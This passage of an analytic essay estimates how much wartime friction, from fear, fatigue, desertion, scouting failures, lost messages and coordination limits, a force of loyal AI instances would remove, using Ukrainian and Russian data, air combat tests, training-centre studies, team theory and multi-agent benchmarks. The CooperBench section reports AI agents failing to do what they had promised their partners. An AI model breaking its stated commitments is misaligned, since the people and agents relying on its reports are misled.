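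Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office counted about 235,000 criminal cases of absence without leave and nearly 54,000 of desertion between January 2022 and September 2025. Under Ukrainian law, absence counts as desertion only if the soldier means to escape service altogether, so the larger figure includes men who overstayed their leave, went home to rest, or left one unit hoping to join another. Both figures are running totals, so they do not fall when a soldier returns, and a man who leaves twice can appear twice.

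In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who was about to become defence minister, told parliament that around 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. The figure seems to be the number missing at one time, which would be more useful than a running total, but it is close enough to the running total that it may have been derived from it. President Volodymyr Zelensky had put the strength of the armed forces at 880,000 a year earlier. The absentees were about 23% of the armed forces if that number included them, and about 19% if it did not.

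In Russia, the independent news outlet Mediazona counted more than 20,000 military court cases for absence, desertion and refusal to obey orders between the mobilisation of September 2022 and the middle of 2025. In September 2025 Mariana Katzarova, a UN special rapporteur, put the number of deserters at no fewer than 50,000. Neither number is directly comparable with the Ukrainian ones. The Ukrainian count starts when an investigation is opened, while Mediazona's includes only cases that reached a court. Russian commanders have often sent absentees back to the front without charging them, so the court count understates how many soldiers leave.

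Loyal copies would not desert, so a force of them would avoid this whole loss. With nobody absent, the Ukrainian army would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large. That understates the benefit, because the infantry probably loses the most men to desertion, and because the figures leave out soldiers who stay but do as little as they can. But many of the men who left had served for years without a proper rest, so part of the loss is due to fatigue, and some of them would have stayed if the fatigue had been cured.

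### What a fearless, tireless soldier would gain

These results allow a lowest and a highest estimate for one soldier. For fear, the highest defensible factor is Rowland's ten, which assumes that fear causes the entire gap between trials and battles. The lowest estimate starts from his factor of seven. Dupuy thought that errors in historical data are generally well below a factor of two, so dividing by two is a generous allowance for bad records. Dividing by two again, to allow for cover, return fire and the enemy's caution, gives 1.75. The second division is a judgment, because nobody has measured how much of the gap those three cause.

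For fatigue, the lowest factor is the 1.09 by which sleepless men in the simulator were slower to engage a target. The highest is 2, from Dupuy's floor. (A soldier who has been awake for four nights may be no use at all, but armies usually let people sleep before that.)

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing fear | 1.75 | 10 |
| Gain from removing fatigue | 1.09 | 2 |
| Both multiplied | 1.9 | 20 |

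A soldier without fear or fatigue would therefore inflict between 2 and 20 times as many casualties with his rifle as an ordinary soldier in the same position. The top of the range is almost certainly too high. Many of the men in Rowland's battles must have been tired as well as frightened, so his factor already includes some fatigue, and multiplying by two for fatigue counts it again. Dupuy treated the daily decline of units in combat as a sign that fear wears out the body. A ceiling of about 10 for both together seems more reasonable. The bottom could also be too high, because it would fall almost to 1 if Rowland's baseline was theoretical effectiveness after all.

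An army of such soldiers would not necessarily be 2 to 20 times as powerful. In Dewar and colleagues' battle model, the effect of numbers is squared in a fight to the finish, while the effect of each soldier's effectiveness is only proportional. An enemy could therefore match a twentyfold advantage in effectiveness with about 4.5 times as many troops, and a 1.9-fold advantage with about 1.4 times as many.

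Rifles also cause only part of the losses an army inflicts. Suppose they cause a fifth, and artillery, drones and other weapons cause the rest. If riflemen become ten times as effective and nothing else changes, the army inflicts 2.8 times as many losses as before (0.8 + 0.2 × 10). The crews of the other weapons would presumably gain something too, but a drone pilot several kilometres behind the front has less fear to lose than a man in a trench. Soldiers are also not all frightened and exhausted at the same time. Major General Ennis Whitehead, a retired American officer who commented on papers at the Military Operations Research Society's symposium, pointed out that an entire division is never equally tired, and advised analysts to put human factors mainly into models of small fights.

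Much of what an army does involves no shooting. If an attack takes ten hours, and nine of them are spent moving up, waiting for fuel and finding the enemy, then winning the firefight ten times as fast reduces the total to 9.1 hours. Tireless troops would also save some of the other nine hours, but we can't estimate how much from a rifle trial. If friction grows with the size of a force, as Dupuy believed, those other hours will be a larger share of the total for an army than for a platoon.

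The enemy would also adapt. Rowland's figures come from battles in which attackers had a fair chance of success, which is presumably why they attacked. Infantry attacks would nearly always fail against defenders who shot as well in battle as in a trial, so a sensible enemy would soon stop attacking with infantry and shell the position instead.

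## How much friction remains when the fighters are in no danger

Rifle trials show how much worse people shoot when someone is trying to kill them. We can also look at how much still goes wrong when the fighters are in little or no danger. Armies and air forces stage such fights as exercises, and in Ukraine both sides now fight real ones with uncrewed machines. Distance, time, scattered information and an opponent are all still present. These natural experiments are imperfect because people still do the thinking. Soldiers on exercise get tired and make mistakes, and drone pilots are further from the danger but can sometimes still be attacked.

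### Air combat with and without live missiles

The best data on real air combat come from the American war in Vietnam. Watts counts more than 280 engagements between April 1965 and January 1973 in which at least one side lost an aircraft. Analysts later reconstructed in detail the last 112 of these, which took place from December 1971 onward. They found that 81% of the crews on both sides who lost their aircraft either did not know they were under attack or noticed too late to respond effectively.

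American pilots call this a breakdown of situation awareness. Situation awareness is an accurate picture of where everyone in or near the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be next. Watts treats having less of it than the enemy as the root cause of four in five losses.

That may overstate the effect, because the 81% describes only the losers. Being unaware probably did make crews more likely to die, since a pilot who sees an attack coming can often turn out of its way. But we don't know what share of the surviving crews also missed an enemy behind them at some point. The closer that share was to 81%, the less it would have helped crews to know more about the aircraft around them.

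Fear might explain some of the 81%, because frightened pilots tend to stop hearing warnings. If fear explained most of it, the pattern should have faded in tests with simulated missiles. US forces flew a large test of this kind, the Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL), over a Nevada range in the late 1970s. F-14s and F-15s fought small F-5Es that stood in for Soviet MiG-21s, while instruments tracked every aircraft. There were 360 valid engagements, from one against one to four against four. The testers varied the number of aircraft on each side and how much help ground controllers gave each side at the start.

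According to Lieutenant Colonel "Shad" Dvorchak, who worked on the analysis, human interactions influenced the results five times as much as variables like the force ratio or the initial help from the ground. But neither side in the tests ever outnumbered the other by more than two to one, and numbers would presumably have mattered more at ten to one. "Human interactions" is also a much wider category than human weakness. It seems to cover whatever the pilots did in response to each other, including clever tactics, and two computer programs would respond to each other too.

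ACEVAL's rules also required pilots to identify a target by eye before shooting, which took away much of the advantage of long-range missiles. A later test of a new radar-guided weapon, the Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM), relaxed that rule in about half of its standard trials. The test began in 1981 and ran more than 1,200 engagements in flight simulators, with crews from ordinary squadrons. The side with AMRAAM came out ahead overall, but Watts reports that situation awareness was still "the single most important factor" in who won, even though people had expected the better missile to decide the long-range fights.

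The simulators removed most of the physical strain as well as the danger. A modern fighter can press its pilot into the seat with a force of nine times his weight, which a simulator on the ground cannot do for more than a moment. So the pattern occurs even without fear or heavy exertion. But a ranking of factors doesn't show how large the pattern is without them. If 78% of the simulated losses took the crew by surprise, fear added very little in Vietnam, but if only 40% did, it added a lot.

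### Attention or information

The tests also don't show whether the pilots lacked information or had it and failed to take it in. One of their hardest jobs was "sorting", or making sure that someone was attacking each opponent. Billy Sparks, a Vietnam veteran who helped to run or analyse three sets of tests, said he had never seen it done perfectly with four or more aircraft on each side. In a famous ACEVAL fight that did not count as a valid trial, one side left two of its four opponents untargeted at the start, and all eight aircraft were "dead" in under two minutes.

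The pilots may have had all four opponents on their radars and lost track of two, or the radars may never have shown those two. An AI instance would be much less likely to lose track of opponents on its radar, but it would have the same trouble as a person with opponents the radar never showed. The data link in the later F-15 exercises doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it both gave pilots more information and made it easier to absorb.

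If four pilots each pick one of four opponents at random, they cover all four only about 9% of the time and leave an average of 1.3 unattacked. Four copies of the same AI that see the same aircraft could cover all four without communicating during the fight, if they had agreed beforehand to number the targets from left to right and each take its own number. But if one copy's radar misses the leftmost aircraft, that copy will number the others incorrectly and may attack a target that another copy has already taken.

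Watts concludes from the tests that friction is a structural feature of combat with humans "in the loop", and the tests support little beyond that.

### Mock battles in the Mojave Desert

At the US Army's National Training Center in California, visiting battalions fight a resident force that imitates a Soviet regiment. Both sides use the same kind of laser equipment as the British rifle trials. The RAND Corporation used the centre as a laboratory for years, and its most useful study for our purposes is about scouting. Goldsmith and Hodges (1987), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, went through the written reports on 113 mock battles. For each attack they judged whether the attackers had learned the defenders' positions and obstacles beforehand, and whether the attack succeeded. The reconnaissance was too unclear to judge in 17 battles, which leaves 96:

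| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting battalion | Good | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Visiting battalion | Poor | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Resident force | Good | 28 | 26 (93%) |
| Resident force | Poor | 5 | 0 |

The visitors' reconnaissance therefore failed in 50 of 63 attacks, or 79%, although nobody was shooting real bullets at their scouts.

The researchers took both judgments from the same written account, so a lost battle might have made its scouting look worse than it was. They checked this with a separate set of 63 attacks, in which the centre's own observers filled in cards. The observers reported that scouts found the main things they were looking for, such as enemy positions and obstacles, only about half the time. In roughly three quarters of the attacks the scouts failed to avoid the enemy, and on average they lost about half their vehicles. Attacks with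 better scouting again went better. This could be because good units are good at everything, but Goldsmith and Hodges reply that most units had both successes and failures.

When a battalion had time to prepare an attack, the scouting plan was ready on time in only a third to two fifths of cases, depending on which of the study's counts is used. Of 13 such attacks with a timely plan, 8 earned the best rating that any attack received, compared with 3 of 27 with a late plan. Commanders also left most of the scouting to a scout platoon of at most six vehicles, and seldom asked artillery observers or helicopters to help.

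### What the resident force knew

The resident force fought in the same desert with the same lasers, and its scouting was good in 28 of 33 attacks. Goldsmith and Hodges warn against a direct comparison, partly because the resident force always had time to prepare. But the gap hardly narrows if we count only the visitors' prepared attacks, in which scouting was good in just 11 of 45. The study attributes much of the resident force's success to constant practice and familiarity with the ground.

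This suggests that a lot of the visitors' trouble came from inexperience, since neither fear nor distance can explain why the resident force found its enemy 85% of the time and the visitors 21%. Copies would all have whatever scouting skill their model had learned, so they would scout as skillfully as the resident force. In an unfamiliar country, though, they would know the terrain no better than the visitors did, and would still have to find out which dry riverbeds will bear a vehicle.

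The resident force sometimes failed too, despite its skill and local knowledge. Before one attack on a tank battalion, the resident force's three observation posts had located every company by mid-afternoon, along with most of the anti-tank missiles. Eight scout vehicles were to find the rest that night, but the defenders destroyed all of them by 1 a.m. The defenders had also changed their positions in several important ways, and the attack essentially failed. Nobody was in danger, and the attackers knew the ground about as well as anyone could. They lost because good information went out of date and the enemy stopped them from replacing it. I see no reason why AI copies in the same eight vehicles would have done much better.

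Mock battles can also add friction of their own. A scout who risks only setting off a buzzer may drive into places he would have avoided in a real war, so some of those vehicles may have been lost because the scouts weren't afraid enough.

### Orders, timetables and friendly fire

Later studies at the centre found similar trouble in headquarters. Grossman's *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center* (1994) concluded that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans, managing the preparations and influencing the battle once it had begun, and that reports over the command radio network were inadequate. Hallmark and Crowley's *Company Performance at the National Training Center* (1997) found that companies, one level down, planned better than they fought and generally controlled direct fire poorly.

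Some of these problems persisted for years. The army has a rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. A 1995 list of lessons, *Develop and Complete Plans or Orders*, reported that most units managed their time badly even though their commanders knew the rule. A 1999 list, *Needs Emphasis Trends*, reported much the same problem. The army monograph *Heavy Brigade Offensive* found that ten years of improvements had not significantly raised the success rate of brigades' reconnaissance.

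Identical AI instances would probably escape much of this. Under the rule, a headquarters with 24 hours until an attack takes 8 to plan and leaves its units 16 to prepare. If AI instances needed half an hour to plan, the units would have 23.5 hours. The scouts would still have to cross the same ground in the dark, but they could start more than seven hours earlier, and late starts seem to have done a lot of harm. Faster planning would reduce some friction that looks structural, because it leaves more time for the slow physical work.

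Friendly fire also happens when the fighters are in no danger. Goldsmith, Sollinger and Grossman (1993), in RAND's *Quantifying The Battlefield*, put ground-to-ground cases at 1 to 3% of the visiting force's kills. In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, Kenneth Steinweg, an army colonel, used the records of real wars to estimate that friendly fire caused 10 to 15% of casualties in most twentieth-century conflicts. Part of this gap may come from differences in counting rather than from fear. RAND's estimate leaves out aircraft, and Steinweg found that the army's training centres calculated the rate in three different ways and that their data supported a figure well above the accepted 2%.

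Experience mattered again in NATO's 2025 Hedgehog exercises, where Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, they simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and in effect put two battalions out of action in a day.

### Strike drones in Ukraine

In the real war those operators came from, the most common measure of friction is how many drones fail. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera until it explodes on the target. *Engines of war* reports that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and where the target is. Such figures date quickly because the two armies keep adapting to each other with new equipment and tactics (Watling and Reynolds, 2025, *Tactical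 Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*).

A drone operator who kept his own statistics gave a slightly better figure in War on the Rocks, an American defence website. In 43% of his unit's sorties, the drone reached the target, identified it correctly, hit it and detonated. He did not count strike requests from headquarters that the unit declined because of weather, technical problems or jamming. If the unit had, hypothetically, declined one request in three, only 29% of requests would have ended in a successful strike.

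His definition of success has four steps, and the hit rate is the product of their success rates. If all four were equally likely to work, a hit rate of 43% would mean that each succeeded about 81% of the time. A pilot who eliminated all failures at one step would then raise the hit rate to only 53%, and one who did so at two steps would raise it to 66%. The real steps are surely unequal, but the example shows why better flying alone may raise the hit rate less than one would hope.

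RUSI's range of 60% to 80% failure gives another rough guide. If skill explained the whole difference, replacing the worst pilots with copies of the best would double the number of drones that arrive, from 20 in 100 to 40, and 60 would still fail. The target's location explains part of the difference, so the gain would be smaller unless the copies flew better than any of the people.

They might well do so, partly because remote control creates friction of its own. A piloted drone needs a link to its pilot, and the enemy can jam that link. An AI instance on board could carry on without it, although it would receive no new information from other instances. That operator's 57% failure rate is therefore an upper limit for a model that flies at least as well as his unit in the same conditions. The figures don't give a lower limit, because neither divides the failures into jamming, weather, faults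 and pilot error. To find one, researchers could fly the same drones at the same targets, half with pilots and half with AI guidance, and record why each one failed.

Ukraine's long-range strike drones fail even more often. They mostly follow a programmed route, so there is no pilot to tire or panic. When Ukraine launches 100 to 150 of them at a well-protected target, about 10 arrive on average, according to a RUSI study described in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones during attacks*. Failure rates this high without a pilot show how much an enemy can do by himself. But a planner who expects them will send 120 drones to get 10 through, and when 10 arrive, the attack has gone according to plan. Even heavy losses are friction in the strict sense only when they exceed what he allowed for. He can also avoid some losses. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones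 Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* notes that Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, and that Ukraine has become better at hitting the undefended ones.

### Robots on the ground

Remotely steered ground robots, small vehicles on wheels or tracks, have quickly become common. Ukraine's completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That total doesn't show how often the robots fail, because the army's software logs successful missions. Units also earn points for each successful mission, which they can exchange for equipment, so they benefit from a higher count.

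Robots do fail. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* lists mines, drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes of their destruction, but doesn't give the frequency of each. Ukrainian drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to a Defence Ministry count in Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry checked the hits on video, but we can't calculate a loss rate without knowing how many robots Russia used. The count also excludes robots that got stuck or lost their signal.

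In a mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a robot to bring back a wounded soldier along a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way. War on the Rocks reports that the mission took 12 hours, so the robot averaged about 2 kilometres an hour, less than half of walking pace. A Russian drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. The robot had a worse road than Clausewitz's traveller, and an enemy as well. Its lack of fear did not shorten the trip, though it was probably why commanders were willing to attempt it.

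Robots have also removed some friction inside the force. Officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps told War on the Rocks that a battle captain with a shared live picture can coordinate units directly, instead of waiting for approval to travel up and down the hierarchy. A robot company commander quoted in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) said robots do not tire as people do, but people must still supply judgment and control.

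The clearest gain so far is in endurance. In late 2025 Ukrainian officers claimed that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days, more than eleven times Freeman's four-day limit for Lee's infantry. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Its operators could presumably take turns. Infantry could do the same if relieving them were easy, but in Ukraine some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions while enemy drones watched. A robot's operators can change over somewhere safer.

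It is uncertain how far this would extend to a whole front. In *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, says ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Most ground drones aren't used for this. In the Ukrainian brigade that has a dedicated battalion of ground robots, about 95% of tasks are supply runs or evacuations, and only 2% are combat.

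## What shared goals remove and what they leave

Exercises and drones take away much of the danger, but people still make the decisions and bring their own aims to them. A mathematical model can remove those aims completely. Economists have worked on such models since the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, credited the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, especially its logistics branch, with encouraging the new scientific work on organisations.

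### Different aims and different information

Principal–agent theory deals with members who have different aims. A principal, such as a commander, relies on an agent, such as a captain, who might prefer to do something else and whose actions the commander can't fully see. The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), deals with members who want the same thing but know different things. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

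Identical loyal instances fit this definition better than almost any group of people. The thought experiment gives them common interests, and their shared weights give them the same initial beliefs. With no competing aims, they suffer no agency loss, but they still suffer information loss, which is the performance an organisation loses because members who share one aim have seen different things. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) pictured each manager as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system, with limited channels to the others. This idealised picture of human managers is close to a literal description of AI instances.

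Better information would also remove some agency loss, because a commander who could see everything would notice a captain hanging back. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves noted that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them. Suitable rewards might remove more of the loss. Groves and Radner mention payment schemes that would, in theory, lead self-interested managers to follow the team's rules, but it is hard to imagine a payment that would reliably outweigh the fear of being killed.

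### Two units and one attack

A small example shows how the two losses interact. Two units face an enemy line. Each unit's sector is clear with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and each unit sees whether its own sector is clear. If both units attack and both sectors are clear, the force gains 10. If only one unit attacks, or both attack when either sector is not clear, the force loses 10. If neither attacks, the payoff is 0.

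If the units share everything they see, they attack only when both sectors are clear. They then gain 10 a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 2.5. If they share nothing and each attacks whenever its own sector is clear, they gain 10 in a quarter of cases but lose 10 in the half of cases in which exactly one sector is clear, for an average of −2.5. Attacking regardless averages −5. The best rule without communication is to hold, which yields 0, so the whole 2.5 depends on communication.

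Now suppose a link between the units works with chance *p*, and both units know whether it is working. Loyal copies attack when the link works and both sectors are clear, which is worth 2.5*p*.

Human units with the same link and the same aim might still hold back from fear. If each does so independently with a probability of 0.1, then when both should attack, both do so 81% of the time and one attacks alone 18% of the time. The average result is 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3 instead of 10, and the expected value falls to 1.575*p*. Even this small chance of holding back reduces the value by 37%, because an attack by one unit is worse than no attack. If each unit held back more than a third of the time, the force would do better never to attack.

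Fearlessness therefore adds 59% to the value when the link works (2.5 ÷ 1.575) and nothing when *p* is 0, since both forces then hold. How much of the total loss it removes also depends on the link:

| Chance that the link works | Value with human units | Value with copies | Share of the human force's loss that copies recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 77% |
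| 1 | 1.575 | 2.5 | 100% |

The loss here is the shortfall from 2.5. Fear and link failures each account for half of that loss when the link works about 73% of the time.

In the earlier calculation about a delayed task, a force without human weaknesses saved the most hours in the worst conditions, because those conditions made the task longer and gave tired people more hours to waste. Here the opposite holds, because a dead link cancels the attack however brave the force is. Real operations contain both kinds of trouble, and the value of fearless copies depends partly on which kind is more common.

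### What being identical adds

Copies can predict each other's rules, but not what the others have seen. In the two-unit example, being able to predict the rule doesn't help when the link is down, because the calculation already assumes that each unit knows the other's rule.

Predicting the other unit's rule becomes useful when messages can be lost. Suppose each unit sends a single report, "clear" or "not clear", and each report independently has a 0.9 chance of arriving. A unit that hears nothing has to decide how to interpret the silence. If both units attack only after hearing "clear", the value is 1.575, the same as with fear and a perfect link, because a lost report holds a unit back just as fear does. If both attack unless they hear "not clear", the value is 2. If they interpret silence differently, the value is 1.75.

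Two copies would probably settle on the same reading, and if it was the better one, they would gain 0.25 over the mismatched pair. Two human units that had agreed on the rule beforehand would gain just as much, so the copies' advantage should be greatest in situations nobody has rehearsed.

Identical units can also have trouble when they need to act differently. If the same model drives two convoys that meet at a single-lane bridge, both may wait or both may go. They need a rule based on a difference between them, such as "the lower unit number crosses first". Such a rule is easy to provide if someone anticipates the problem.

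### Messages that may not arrive

Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that two units cannot guarantee a joint attack by exchanging messages if any message may get lost and neither unit would attack without hearing from the other. If some exchange did guarantee it, the sender of the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the units could do without that message. The same reasoning would then eliminate each earlier message until none was left.

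The proof does not depend on fear or private interest, so it applies to copies too. Copies can still attack together without messages if they have a plan in advance. Halpern and Moses allow for facts that a designer puts into every processor beforehand, and for a clock that all of them can read, so copies with a standing order to attack at five o'clock would attack together. But the order gives them no news about the sectors, and in the example attacking regardless is worth −5.

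A sensible commander also doesn't need a guarantee. Halpern and Moses point out that the units can attack together with high probability if messages arrive often enough, but they leave the details to the reader. One way is for the first unit to send "clear" three times. If the second unit receives at least one of these and its own sector is clear, it answers "attack" three times and attacks at the agreed hour. The first unit attacks if it receives at least one answer. If each message has a 0.9 chance of arriving, the value is 2.49, almost as high as with a perfect link, and one unit attacks alone only about once in 4,000 occasions.

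| Rule | Each message arrives with chance 0.9 | Enemy jams everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only after hearing "clear" | 1.575 | 0 |
| Attack unless hearing "not clear" | 2 | −2.5 |
| Report and answer, three times each | 2.49 | 0 |

The second column assumes messages get lost independently, as they might in bad weather, but a jammer can stop all three copies of a message at once. An enemy who let the reports through and jammed only the answers would make the second unit attack alone whenever both sectors were clear, and the average result would fall to −2.5. So the difficulty the proof describes is minor when losses are random but serious when an opponent can choose which messages to stop.

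### The time it takes to pool reports

Even with a perfect link, copies need time to combine what they know. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and studied how quickly a given number of them could reach a decision. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give his result as a formula: *P* identical managers can reduce *N* reports to one in

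N/P + log₂(P)

units of time. Each manager first works through an equal share of the reports, which takes N/P units. They then merge their results in pairs, so the number still working halves at every step.

One manager needs 1,024 units of time to process 1,024 reports, 32 managers need 37, and 512 need 11. Adding another 512 managers would save no time, because the extra round of merging takes as long as the reading it saves. If every instance in a force has one report to contribute, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of instances, from 11 units for 1,024 instances to about 21 for a million.

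Such a slowly growing delay would hardly matter to copies. If each step took a tenth of a second, a million of them could pool their reports in about two seconds. However, the formula assumes that all the reports arrive at once, that managers make no mistakes, and that merging two reports gives one no longer than either. The last assumption holds when managers add up numbers, such as the remaining fuel, or pick the largest. But full accounts of two valleys merge into one that is twice as long. If nobody leaves anything out, the last of 1,024 instances has to read 1,023 pages from the others, and nearly all of the time saved is lost.

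Schulte and Grüner dropped the assumption that managers make no mistakes. Their managers look for the best of many options by comparing two at a time, and sometimes throw out the better one. Suppose 5% of comparisons go wrong. With 1,024 options and as many managers, the best option has to survive ten comparisons, and does so about 60% of the time. A single manager working through the list would end up with the best option only about 2% of the time, because it would usually have to survive hundreds of comparisons. Parallel work is therefore faster and more accurate, provided the mistakes are independent. Copies that all undervalue the same option would lose much of the gain in accuracy.

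Delay also makes information old. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) studies an organisation that divides a resource among many shops whose needs keep changing. A central office that serves *n* shops directly takes 4 + log₂(n) periods to work out the shares, or 14 periods for 1,024 shops. If 32 divisions each serve 32 shops, each division takes only 9 periods to work out its shops' shares, but the central office splits the resource among the divisions using data that are 18 periods old.

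Suppose each shop's need is 0.9 times its previous period's need plus a random change. The correlation between the data and the present need is then 0.39 when the data are 9 periods old, 0.23 at 14 periods and 0.15 at 18. Local decisions get better while central ones get worse. In Van Zandt's model, the faster needs change, the smaller the best organisation is.

His processors share one memory, and communication between them uses no time or other resources. He chose this setup to show that the benefit of decentralisation comes from the time that computing takes. So the argument applies even to AI instances that could read each other's working memory. A general with a million loyal copies would still have reason to let a squadron decide for itself. How much he should delegate depends on how long a period in the model lasts. If it is a fraction of a second, he would need to leave decisions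 to the unit on the spot only during very fast events, such as the last moments of a missile's flight.

### Planning for units that see different things

A force can try to manage with fewer messages by working out before the battle what each unit should do after anything it might see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) examines how hard this planning is for agents that share one reward but observe different things.

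Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible rules. In the two-unit example, each unit can see one of two things and do one of two things, so it has four possible rules and the pair has 16 combinations. If each unit instead makes ten yes-or-no observations before it decides, there are 1,024 possible sequences of observations. A rule must assign "attack" or "hold" to each sequence, so each unit has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

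A single commander who saw everything could work out the best action for each sequence of observations separately. With two units, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after sequences that the first has not seen, so the planner has to search through pairs of rules, one for each unit.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest in the class NEXP. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential). For a single agent with incomplete information, the known exact methods need only exponential time. The NEXP result assumes that the planner wants the best possible plan, knows all the probabilities and plans for a limited number of steps.

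The problem is hard because the agents observe different things. Conflicting aims cannot be the cause, since the agents share a single reward. The number of agents is not enough to explain the difficulty either, because agents that all see the same things can plan as if they were one. A force of copies spread over a front would face this difficulty, since its members would often see different things.

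### Whether battles resemble the worst case

Bernstein and colleagues' result concerns the worst case and need not describe a typical battle. They proved it with a special problem built from a tiling puzzle. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of a huge grid and picks a tile for it without knowing where the other agent's square is. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one correct tiling of the whole grid. To be sure of avoiding it, they have to solve the whole puzzle beforehand. It is hard to think of a battle like that. Most units depend closely on a few neighbours and hardly at all on a unit 100 kilometres away, which should make planning much easier. Armies also make do with plans that are good enough.

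Groves and Radner found a case in which very little communication is nearly as good as complete communication. A resource manager has a limited supply to divide among *n* enterprises, each of which knows only its own needs. He announces a price, each enterprise replies with one number, its demand, and he divides the supply. This is a one-round version of the price mechanism that Hayek admired. The loss compared with everyone knowing everything stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises there are, while the benefit of communicating grows at least in proportion to their number. If the limit were 1 and the benefit were 1 per enterprise, the loss would be at most about a tenth of the benefit with 10 enterprises and a thousandth with 1,000.

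They assumed that conditions vary independently between enterprises and that payoffs are quadratic, so that an error half as large reduces the payoff by a quarter as much. Payoffs from dividing fuel among units may be roughly quadratic, since a unit that gets 3% too little can usually carry on. Payoffs from the joint attack are not, because one misunderstanding turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10. Team theory is therefore fairly encouraging about copies that run supplies, which is most of what Ukraine's ground robots do, and less encouraging about copies that must strike simultaneously from different places.

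People usually defend worst-case results by arguing that an enemy in war will look for the worst case. This is a good argument about unreliable links, because a jammer needs only to know when a message matters. It is weaker for planning, because an enemy who wanted to give the copies a problem as hard as the tiling puzzle would have to build it out of roads, units and weather, which is presumably much harder than jamming the radio.

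## How groups of AI instances have worked together

Real groups of AI instances often misread messages and depart from the agreed rule, contrary to what team theory assumes. Most of the evidence about such groups comes from software projects, because researchers can check a program by running tests on it. Researchers call the instances in these projects agents, meaning that they work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a file editor.

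Waiting, duplicated work and stale information are structural, because anyone who divides work among several places would suffer from them. Misreading an instruction and drifting from the task are faults of the particular model, neither human-specific nor structural, and a better model might not have them.

### Two copies against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest experiment to a force of identical AI instances. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same program and asked each to add a different feature. Each copy saw only its own assignment and worked in a separate workspace, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. Over 652 tasks, pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single instance that added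 both features.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been easier than average, since pairs did so well on them. If each agent had its own independent chance of failing, then based on the result for two, success rates would be about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If each pair of agents had its own independent chance of clashing, they would be 32% and 10%. The actual rates lie in between, so each extra agent seems to have clashed with some of the others but not all.

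The researchers also read 50 failed runs to see what went wrong. In 42% of them, one agent clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the other 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. Most of these failures came from flaws in the model itself, although they could do harm only because the work was split between two agents.

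The result fits poorly with the idea that copies can predict each other, because these models seldom seem to have tried to. They spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not measurably raise the success rate. In one failed run, the agents agreed on exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values the code should use.

Comparing pairs of instances with a single instance puts the pairs at a greater disadvantage than a war would, because one instance can do both jobs in software, while a force needs instances in different places whenever the links between them are slow or unreliable. The experiment also had no human pairs, so we don't know whether people with the same separate workspaces would have done better.

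### Tasks that suit a group

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that the value of a group depends heavily on the task. They compared single agents with four kinds of group, all with equal computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. They used nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

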